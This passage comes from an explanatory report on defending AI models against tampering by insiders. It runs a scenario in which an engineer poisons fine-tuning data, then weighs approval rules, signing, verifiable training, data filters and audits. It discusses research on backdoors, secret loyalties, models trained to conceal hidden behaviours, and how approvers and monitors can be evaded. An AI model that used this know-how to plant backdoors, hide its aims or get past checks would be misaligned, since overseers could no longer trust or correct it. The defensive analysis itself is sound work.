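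According to the version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When it announced the new protections later that month, Anthropic said it still had to work on defences against more sophisticated insiders. It was also still trying to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

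Anthropic has since broadened its aims, and as of October 2026 the security goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) cover sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, counts both theft and deliberate malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents. Under the roadmap, the company wants central records of all critical development work by January 2027, and AI systems that search these records for concerning behaviour by human or AI insiders. By July 2027 it aims to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its model training, among other things. These dates are targets, though, and a search of the records can find a bad change only after someone has made it.

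Banerjee and Aarne propose a rule aimed more directly at tampering. They want several people to authorise every new model deployment, every dataset change and every update to the filters that screen training data. For deployments, they add an independent check that the model in service matches the checkpoint the approvers authorised. A log would record who approved the model, what tests it went through and how the developer intended it to behave.

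Under their proposal, Ruth would need a second person to approve her examples, and another approval to weaken the filter beforehand. It would make sense to require approval for changes to the system prompt too. Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of the security measures they recommend slow people down, which keeps companies from adopting them.

### Who chooses the approver

Suppose Ruth has nine colleagues who are allowed to approve her batch, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly agreeing to it. If the system picks one of them at random and that person's decision is final, she succeeds 2% of the time. If she can go from one to the next until somebody agrees, she fails only when all nine refuse. Her chance of success is

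1 − 0.98⁹ = 0.166, or 16.6%

She is about eight times as likely to succeed, even though every colleague is as careful as before. The table extends the example to rules that require more than one approval.

| Approvals needed | Ruth may ask all nine colleagues | The system assigns exactly as many colleagues as it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.0008% |

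One randomly assigned approver gives nearly as much protection as two approvers Ruth can choose, and takes half as much of her colleagues' time.

These figures assume that the colleagues make mistakes independently. If they share blind spots, they will tend to give the same answer, so asking around helps Ruth less and extra approvals help Fernhill less. In the beta-factor model, if a tenth of each approver's mistakes have shared causes, two assigned approvers would both wrongly agree about 0.23% of the time, nearly six times the figure in the table.

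Colleagues also differ in how often they wrongly agree, and Ruth may know who is most likely to. Suppose that eight of them wrongly agree 1% of the time and the ninth, who is always in a hurry, does so 10% of the time. The average is still 2%, so random assignment gives the same result as before. If Ruth can choose, she can ask the ninth first and have a one in ten chance of success without a series of recorded refusals.

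Random assignment protects Fernhill only if Ruth cannot withdraw a request and resubmit it to get a different approver. Nine draws would bring her chance back to 16.6%. A refusal and the reason for it should therefore stay attached to the change, where the next approver will see them. The system also has to draw from people qualified to judge that kind of change, and a specialised team may have only two or three.

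### Seeing the change itself

Ruth might describe her batch as "2,000 new examples of login code, all tests passed", but she could write the same description for an honest batch. If Daniel sees only the description, his decision cannot depend on whether the examples are bad.

Daniel therefore needs to see the change itself, on a system that Ruth does not control. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, approvers saw a routine transaction on their screens and signed a different one. His approval should also apply to one exact version of the batch, identified by its hash, so that any later edit cancels it. Otherwise Ruth could submit a clean batch and add the altered examples after he has approved it.

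Daniel's chance of catching Ruth also depends on how the system presents the change. The 300 altered examples make up 0.6% of the dataset of 50,000. If Daniel reads 100 random examples from the whole dataset, he has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one altered example. If he would recognise the flaw in one out of five altered examples, his chance of catching Ruth is only about 11%.

Now suppose the system shows Daniel only what has changed since the last approved version. Ruth's batch contains 2,000 examples, 15% of them altered. A random sample of 100 will include about 15 altered examples, which raises Daniel's chance of recognising at least one to about 95%. If Ruth picks the sample, his chance falls to zero because she can leave out every altered example.

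The 95% is optimistic. All the altered examples contain the same kind of flaw, so if Daniel does not see why the first one is dangerous, he will probably miss the other fourteen. Some poisoned data may also have no visible flaw. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. A human approver reading the same text would probably do no better.

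### Two nurses and one dose

Much of the evidence on how well people work as second checkers comes from hospitals, because many of them require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) studied nine wards of a children's hospital in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and noted how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's medical record to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

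The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. But only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. Nearly all the other checks were "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that may have influenced the other, for example by reading out the dose she had calculated. An approver who reads Ruth's summary before her examples may be influenced in the same way.

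Where the hospital required double-checking, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The comparison group was small, because only 231 doses had an incomplete check or none. The study therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit from primed checks, and it included too few independent checks to measure their effect.

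Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked than for those they didn't. The nurses may have paid more attention when the check was their own idea. More careful nurses may also ask for more checks, in which case the check itself may have done little.

Results from other studies are similarly mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that there was too little evidence that two checkers do better than one. It rated only three of the studies as good. One of these, at a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. Another found no significant effect overall, and the third measured only how often nurses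 followed the procedure.

The largest trial in the review, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three wards for older patients. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. On these figures, the second nurse let through about 71% of the errors that would have occurred with one nurse. An independent checker who missed only 10% would have cut the rate to about 0.3. But the researchers relied on charts and voluntary incident reports, so they probably missed many errors.

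Koyama and colleagues describe an experiment that came closer to a test of deliberate tampering, because the researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. In it, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient. With single-checking, 9% of nurses noticed the wrong dose and 54% noticed the wrong drug. With double-checking, 33% noticed the wrong dose and 100% noticed the wrong drug.

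That is better than independent checks would predict. If two nurses each had a 9% chance of noticing the wrong dose, at least one would notice it about 17% of the time. But the sample was small, and the result for the dose was compatible with no effect. The double-checkers also handled a different drug, insulin, which nurses may treat with more care whatever the rules are, and two-thirds of them still missed the wrong dose.

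Double-checking worked less well in simulated emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers counted 29 errors that nurses could still have caught by double-checking, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake. This is a reason to be wary of hurried approvals, such as those for an urgent model fix.

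Some checkers skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise with planted hazards, the median participant performed one of the double-check's seven steps. Koyama and colleagues cite other explanations from interviews and similar studies: checking becomes automatic, each person relies on the other to be careful, and junior nurses hesitate to correct senior ones. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, adds interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a particular check is unnecessary.

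The percentages in these studies do not carry over to model updates. Nurses check for honest mistakes, often in a few minutes on a busy ward. An approver at Fernhill may have hours for the task and software that highlights every change. But Ruth, unlike a nurse who gets a dose wrong, will write her examples to survive a careful reading.

The way the checks decayed is more likely to carry over to model updates. In the children's hospital, compliance was high, but almost none of the checks were independent. A developer that only counts approvals could have the same problem despite equally good figures. It would learn more by recording what each approver opened and for how long, and by occasionally planting a bad change.

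Good checks also take time. In the children's hospital, double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If Daniel spends two minutes on each of 100 examples, one review takes more than three hours, and 1,000 reviews a year would occupy about two people full-time. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, accepted that good studies were scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. The same advice would suit Fernhill, which could reserve full reviews for training data, weights and the system prompt.

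### Code reviewers and bribed officials

Code review is closer to Daniel's job than checking medicines is. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to look for vulnerabilities in a small web application. None found all the known vulnerabilities, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate.

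Instructions can greatly affect what reviewers catch. *Less Is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 150 participants. Reviewers told to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability as those given no such instruction. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. Fernhill could easily adopt the instruction by asking approvers how a batch could cause harm as well as whether it does what the author promised.

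These experiments apply quite directly to Ruth's examples, which contain flawed code that a trained reader could recognise. They apply less well to other kinds of poisoned data, where each example may look harmless and the harm comes from what the model learns from all of them together. The reviewers in the experiments also did not face a colleague who knew their habits and had written the flaw to get past them.

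A second approver may also be corrupt. Businesses and governments often call two-party approval the four-eyes principle, and use it to prevent bribery. Jan Schikora tested it in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), using a laboratory game in which officials could accept bribes. Officials who decided in pairs behaved more corruptly than those who decided alone. Their messages suggested that the wish for profit tended to outweigh concern for other people in their discussions.

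The result is a reason not to assume that two people are always more honest than one, but collusion was easier in the game than it would be at Fernhill. Both officials in a pair could gain from the bribe, and they discussed the decision together. Ruth would first have to find out whether a colleague would take money, and if she guessed wrong, the colleague could report her.

Random assignment makes this much harder for her. If Ruth can choose her approver, she needs only one accomplice. If the system picks one of her nine colleagues at random, she has to bribe five of them for a better than even chance of getting an accomplice. If it picks two and both must agree, bribing five gives her only a 28% chance that both are accomplices, and any of the five could turn her in.

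## How do access controls and signatures keep a model from being altered?

Fernhill can assign Ruth's batch to Daniel at random, but an intruder who logs in as Daniel can approve it. Two-party approval therefore depends on access control, which determines who can log in and what each person can do. Signatures can show whether somebody has altered a file despite these controls.

### Proving identity

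A password alone is weak evidence of identity because anyone who learns it can use it. More than 97% of attacks on accounts target passwords, according to Microsoft figures in The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof, such as a code in a text message, a prompt in a phone app or a physical security key.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, measured how well multifactor authentication (MFA) protected business accounts at Microsoft, their employer. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and the researchers used the results to estimate the break-in rate for all accounts. Attackers broke into about 1% of accounts without MFA and 0.008% of accounts with it, a 99.22% reduction in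 risk. The study was observational, and organisations that require MFA may also be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate its estimated effect.

Meyer and colleagues also estimated how often the second factor fails once the password has failed, which is the rate that matters for layered defences. The second factor stopped 98.56% of attacks on 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had tried to use a leaked password. Text messages failed 1.66% of the time and Microsoft's phone app just under 1%. The study did not measure hardware keys separately.

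These averages mostly reflect low-effort attacks on large numbers of people. Google's *New research* (2019) gives separate figures for targeted attacks, which are closer to what an AI developer would face. Codes sent by text stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. In bulk phishing, criminals send many people to a fake login page. Phone prompts stopped 90% of targeted attacks. No user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing, though Google did not say how many such users it had studied.

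A July 2022 attack on the internet company Cloudflare shows why keys work better. At least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's login page. The fake page instantly sent the attackers whatever people typed, including one-time codes, which the attackers could have entered on the real page before the codes expired. According to Cloudflare (2022), three employees gave away their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because every employee used a hardware key. The key's response works only for the web address that requested it, so a fake page cannot collect a response that the real page will accept.

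Attackers have since found ways around the keys. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes fake login pages that disable the hardware key, so victims use a weaker login method. Researchers found 4,148 stolen session cookies in the service's control panel. A session cookie keeps someone logged in, and a thief who copies it may need neither the password nor the key. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports a similar trade in credentials for AI services. Townsend (2026), in *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets*, describes software that registers the attacker's login credential on the victim's account. That credential keeps working after the victim changes the password.

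Fernhill would therefore have to remove the weaker login methods, end sessions quickly and require approval for every new key. None of this would hinder Ruth, because she logs in with her own account.

### Limiting what each account can do

Ruth's role determines what she can access after she logs in. She can add and edit examples, while a release engineer can copy checkpoints to the servers, and neither can do the other's job. An intruder who takes over Ruth's account gets only her permissions and would need another account to replace a checkpoint. But narrow roles cannot stop someone from misusing the permissions their job requires.

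Banerjee and Aarne propose limiting what people know, as well as what they can access, by having separate teams build different stages of the data filter. Ruth might learn how one stage works, but would find it harder to design examples that pass every stage. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this could produce worse filters and give more power to the few people who understand the whole system. They also recommend storage that lets people add a new version of a dataset but never change an old one. Ruth could still submit her batch, but could not later delete the altered examples to hide what she had done.

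Software needs narrow roles too. A training job runs under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Anyone who can change the job's code can use everything that account can access, even if their own role doesn't allow it.

Temporary permissions reduce the time in which an intruder can do damage. If a release engineer can write to checkpoint storage for only one hour a week, an intruder who briefly takes over the account at a random moment has a 0.6% chance of having that access, compared with 100% if the permission is permanent. An intruder who keeps control of the account can still wait for that hour, or request access and hope the approver agrees.

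### Isolating the weights

A developer can also keep the weights on machines that most staff and software cannot reach. How isolated those machines should be depends on which attackers the developer needs to stop. In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels for AI companies. A company at Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at Level 2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 adds the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and Level 5 adds those states' top-priority operations. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* explains that RAND based the levels on 38 ways of attacking a company.

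The task force is a non-profit project that works out how AI companies could reach Security Level 5 (SL5). It published a first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers, and assumes a state might spend up to $1 billion on an operation.

*Security Architecture*, the part of the standard that describes the design, places the weights in "weight enclaves" on a network with no outside connections. An enclave contains only the software it needs and runs only code that the developer has specifically allowed. This list of approved code may be the most useful requirement for integrity, because an intruder who gets a malicious program into the enclave still has to get it onto the list before it can run. Where the network connects two sites, the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers,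 so a flaw in one product should not be enough to expose it.

The standard also limits how much data can physically cross an enclave's boundary. This is a strong defence against theft but a weak one against tampering, which can require far less data. At one million bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave, while a megabyte of altered training examples could arrive in eight seconds.

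Isolation can stop remote intruders and unapproved software, but it does not stop an insider who works in the enclave, or harmful data or code that the developer deliberately brings in. The standard includes staff security as one of its five areas but lists personnel vetting among its open questions.

Publishing these requirements does not show that any company meets them. The SL5 Task Force (2026) wrote that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5, and that its goal is for companies to be able to activate that level within six months of choosing to do so.

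### From checkpoint to server

Signatures can reveal an alteration that access controls failed to prevent. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, explains how the format works.

Suppose Fernhill uses the format for its next update. The model consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the tokeniser, which divides text into pieces the model can process. The signing program first computes a hash of each file, commonly with SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash. To make a poisoned file with the same hash as the original, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, far more than any computer could make.

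The program then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If an intruder replaces a weights file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If the intruder then changes the manifest to match, the signature is no longer valid, and only someone with the private key can make a new one. The manifest can also cover datasets and configuration files, so Fernhill could include its system prompt and filters.

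The signature shows who vouched for the files, while a provenance record shows how the developer produced them. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google uses such records. The paper considers a record useful for security only if a trusted system creates it automatically while producing the file in an isolated environment. If Ruth could write the record herself, she could leave anything out.

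Google turned its internal rules into a public framework called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which has three main levels for building software. Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign that record. At Level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the code that users run.

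The higher levels are difficult to reach for AI models because, as Chaudhuri and colleagues explain, training takes a long time, needs specialised chips and is hard to isolate. Researchers often train a model through a series of improvised steps, and some training software lets them add data or code to a job that is already running. A provenance record that covered only the original instructions would miss these additions.

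Before a Fernhill server loads the model, it recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed manifest. It also has to check who signed, because Ruth could sign a corrupted model with her own key and the signature would be mathematically valid. The OpenSSF software can therefore require the signature to come from a particular identity.

Google enforces a similar rule for ordinary software through Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is the system that manages its servers). A program can run only if several people have approved its code, an approved system has built it and a tamper-evident record identifies the source code. In April 2024 Google was still extending this protection to models. It was beginning to sign records linking each model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider could not overwrite the weights without being noticed.

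A check made when a model is loaded cannot detect later changes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking periodically that the model in service still matches its reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Without such a channel, an intruder who controls the server could run altered weights and report the original hashes.

Legitimate changes complicate the comparison. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely so that it runs faster. The quantised files have different hashes, so Fernhill would need to sign them separately and record which original they came from.

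| Alteration at Fernhill | Would these checks reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder replaces a weights file after signing | Yes, at loading, because the file's hash no longer matches the manifest |
| The intruder also corrects the manifest | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| An administrator alters the weights on a running server | Only if Fernhill rechecks the model in service |
| An engineer secretly edits the system prompt | Only if the manifest covers the prompt and the server rechecks it |
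| Someone restores an old signed model with a known fault | Only if the server also checks which version Fernhill has approved |
| Someone replaces a checkpoint before the final signing | Only if the training job signed the checkpoint when saving it, and someone checks |
| Ruth edits the dataset after Daniel approves it | Yes, if Fernhill compares the dataset's hash with the one Daniel approved |
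| Daniel approves a batch that contains Ruth's 300 altered examples | No |

Signing every checkpoint would also stop an attacker who interrupts a long training job from making it restart from a corrupted file. But checkpoints can be huge, and signing them can delay training. In 2024, Google's signing software left checkpoint signing off by default.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing can show that a file is the one Fernhill approved, but not that Fernhill should have approved it. If Daniel misses Ruth's 300 examples, Fernhill will train a poisoned model, sign it and send it to the servers, which will correctly confirm that nobody has altered it. Once someone discovers the flaw, Fernhill can use its records to trace the examples to Ruth's account and find every model that trained on them.

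Someone who steals a signing key can produce a valid signature for any model. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OpenSSF format, reduces this risk by using temporary keys that expire shortly after use. However, someone who can log in as the authorised signer can still obtain a new key. An intruder who controls an automatic signing system may not need the key, because the system will sign whatever they submit.

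Access controls and signatures can fail together if both depend on the same login system. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) makes a similar point about its own field, that the most serious failures rarely come from one missing control and more often come from several gaps that attackers can exploit in sequence. Fernhill could make its signatures more independent by keeping the release key on a separate device that two people must operate.

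Signatures also offer no protection if developers don't use them. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lets developers sign their uploads, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that few did, probably, they thought, because managing the signing keys takes work.

### Verifying a model during training

Fernhill checks a finished model by comparing it with a fixed set of hashes. Banerjee and Aarne point out that there is no stable hash during training. The weights change at every step, so legitimate training and tampering both produce a new hash.

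Fernhill could save a copy of the weights after each step, but this would take an enormous amount of storage. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 200 gigabytes, and copies from 100,000 steps would take 20 million gigabytes. The copies also wouldn't show whether the approved data and code produced the weights. To check that, an auditor has to repeat the step from the same starting weights and compare the results.

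Even an honest repeat may give a different answer, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer that keeps three digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it rounds the result to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and different chips add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even the same chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently, and that small differences can accumulate into different final weights.

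If an auditor accepts results that nearly match, an attacker might hide a change within the permitted margin. *OVIG* (2026) warns that this risk grows when more training steps pass between checks.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated the differences instead. At the company Gensyn, they trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights, using software that performs each calculation in a fixed order. The software also generates the same random numbers on every machine and supplies the training data in the same sequence, however many chips share the work. Repeating a step gives exactly the same result on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor.

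Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step and compare the resulting hash with the published one. If the trainer had secretly added data at that step, the hashes would differ.

Achieving this certainty slowed training to about a fifth of the speed of standard optimised software on six machines with eight chips each. Computing the hashes slowed it further, to about 15% of the standard speed, although Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that extra slowdown. They could train on only about a tenth of the data used for a comparable open model, and their model did worse on tests.

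Repeating the whole training run on one ordinary machine is also impractical, so the proposal is for many independent auditors to check different steps. The protection depends on how many steps they cover. If they repeat a random 1% of steps, they have a 1% chance of catching an attacker who altered a single step. The chance rises to 63% for 100 altered steps and 95% for 300. An attacker might not need to alter many steps, since a few training examples may be enough to create a backdoor.

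Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept less certainty in return for much less overhead. Their system adds a signed entry to a chain of records at every training step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step. To save time, the system computes the weights' fingerprint from a smaller mathematical summary of them. Liu and Sharma prove that any change the summary misses must affect many weights. The system also repeats a random selection of steps, which can catch such changes.

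For a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. But the fast version relies on a deliberately obscured program running on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma must assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program, though a well-funded attacker might be able to. Both projects also used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so their overhead at that scale remains uncertain.

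Researchers are also trying to replace repeated steps with mathematical proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a trainer prove that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the private data behind it. The proof ties a fine-tuning run to a particular dataset and set of instructions. Liu and Sharma say such methods are usually too slow for practical use, and cite one that takes up to a second per step for a model with only 10 million weights.

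Another option is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running. *OVIG* calls this important but incomplete, because attackers may exploit flaws in the chip or in the computer around it.

All these methods check whether training followed the declared data and code. They could reveal a researcher who adds examples to a running job, or an intruder who replaces a checkpoint halfway through. But they would not reveal Ruth's attack, because her 300 examples are part of the declared dataset. Every step would match even if an auditor repeated the entire training run.

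## Can tests before release reveal a tampered model?

Signatures and training records cannot reveal Ruth's 300 examples, so someone has to notice a problem in the examples or in the model trained on them.

If Fernhill tested the finished model with twenty different sets of questions, every set would depend on a tester typing a prompt that sets off the flaw, so all of them would miss a trigger that nobody thought of. Tests are less likely to all miss the same flaw if they examine different things.

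| Test | What testers examine | Tampering it could reveal | What it shares with other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training examples, before the model learns from them | Visibly harmful examples, including Ruth's if the filter recognises weak login code | Like behavioural tests, it depends on someone having thought of the harm |
| Behavioural tests | The finished model's answers | Sabotage, a general slant, or a backdoor whose trigger a tester happens to use | Like a trial release, they miss a backdoor if nobody types the trigger |
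| Comparison with the previous version | Differences in answers, weights or internal activity | A swapped model, or an unexpected change on one topic | Comparing answers has the same blind spot as behavioural tests |
| White-box audit | The weights, and the activity inside the model as it works | A hidden aim that does not appear in the answers | Auditors often use the same prompts as behavioural testers |
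| Gradual release | Results for a small share of real users | Faults that appear only in real use | Staff may judge the results with the same tools they used before release |

### Filtering the training data

A data filter must be very accurate if an attacker needs only a few bad examples, and a few hundred can be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

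For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make bigger models harder to poison. The number also mattered more when they fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, so Fernhill cannot protect itself just by adding more good data. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

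Banerjee and Aarne use this result to work out how accurate a filter would have to be. They assume 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 287,000 poisoned tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, only one token in a thousand gets through, so the attacker has to supply a thousand times as many:

250 × 1,150 ÷ 0.001 ≈ 287 million tokens

They imagine a model with 5 trillion weights that trains on 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's 287 million tokens would be 0.00029% of that text. If the filter caught only 99%, the attacker would need 29 million tokens. Souly and colleagues give a longer average document length, 1,680 tokens, which would raise the 287 million to 420 million without changing the argument.

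This calculation extrapolates a long way, because the imagined model is nearly 400 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the filter catches every kind of poison equally well. An attacker who found a kind that the filter always missed would need only the original 250 documents.

Banerjee and Aarne note that they also assume the filter never removes harmless text. If it removed 0.1% of that text, it would discard 100 billion harmless tokens, about 350 for every poisoned one. Staff who checked its removals by hand would rarely see poisoned text.

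Fernhill is in a better position because its fine-tuning dataset is small. If Ruth needed to get 300 altered examples past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, she would have to submit 300,000, six times the size of the dataset. The filter could therefore work well against an insider even if it works poorly against someone who can publish unlimited text on the internet. This assumes the insider cannot write examples that the filter fails to recognise.

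A language model can also filter data by reading and judging each example. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this on data they had used to create secret loyalties. They had fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user's views suggested that the acts would help one particular politician. In test conversations, the models did this about 70% of the time when those conditions were met, and almost never otherwise.

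Lamerton and Roger then trained three more versions of the middle-sized model, with poisoned conversations diluted to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning they were. In the first dataset, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third.

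These numbers are small, so they allow only a rough estimate. The three samples would have contained about 22 poisoned conversations and 278 harmless ones. Nine of the poisoned conversations and six of the harmless ones got the highest rating. At those rates, a filter that read all 50,000 of Fernhill's examples would flag about 120 of Ruth's and about 1,100 harmless ones. Someone who checked 50 of the flagged examples would see about five of hers, and one might be enough to start an investigation. The filter would probably do worse than this, because weak login code is harder to notice than encouragement of political violence.

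Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects Phantom Transfer or two other kinds of disguised data poisoning. They recommend testing filters on the kinds they can recognise, by planting known bad examples in the data and checking that the filter removes them. This check would also help Fernhill notice if someone had replaced the filter with a weaker one.

### Testing the model's answers

In a behavioural test, people or programs give the model prompts and judge its answers. This can reveal sabotage that lowers the model's scores, but a backdoor may hardly affect them. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, these models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of that of similar models without backdoors. On one of the tests, which measures truthfulness,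 the difference reached 10% for some attacks. An odd change in a single score may therefore deserve attention even if the average looks normal.

Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could find the models' secret loyalty by questioning them. They tried five methods: asking the model outright, writing the first words of its answer for it, writing the first words of a private planning note for it, prompting it without the usual chat format, and having it write the user's side of the conversation too.

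They also varied how much the auditor knew. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that these can include secret loyalties. The third level added the kind of conversation that activated the loyalty, and the fourth gave the politician's name instead. At the fifth, the auditor knew both.

At the first three levels, none of the methods detected the loyalty in 1,350 responses from the three main models. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result was 17%, from asking the middle-sized model directly. At the fifth level, the auditor already knew about the loyalty and only had to confirm it, but this was still difficult. An automated auditor called Petri elicited behaviour that looked loyal in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models, but also in 70% of conversations with the original, harmless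 version of the smallest model.

In the same experiments, the AI filter picked out some of the poisoned conversations. Reading the data worked better than questioning the model for detecting this loyalty, though questioning could work better against an attack with better-disguised data.

Fernhill has an advantage over these auditors because it knows who its customers are. If it has 2,000 business customers, testers could give the model the same 50 login tasks for each one, changing only the names in the code, and run a security scanner on the 100,000 answers. If the share of flawed programs was much higher for one bank than for the other customers, the testers would have found both the trigger and the flaw. They need the comparison because any coding model sometimes writes weak code. But the method works only if the scanner recognises the flaw and the trigger is one of the names tested.

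Finding a trigger without such a list is much harder. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them all by how often they produced the bad behaviour in their models. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. On one model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour, so the trigger's first place on that model meant little. Three methods that had to construct the trigger from scratch never found it.

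Testers can also let the model write freely, in the hope that it will repeat some of its poisoned training data. In an experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 such texts was related to the backdoor.

AI investigators can ask many more questions than people can. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, rising to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write varied prompts. Every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures do not show how often the investigator would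 report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

Another tool gave the investigator summaries of conversations that Petri had already held with the model. The investigator's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. It identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animals in 37, down from 60. Investigators that read the summaries asked far fewer questions of their own and often pursued ideas from the summaries instead. As with the nurses' primed checks, this is a reason to run tests separately and compare the results afterwards.

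Tests should also resemble real use, since a backdoor's trigger may appear in customers' projects but not in test questions. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. Their measure of how well test conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

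### Comparing the new version with the old one

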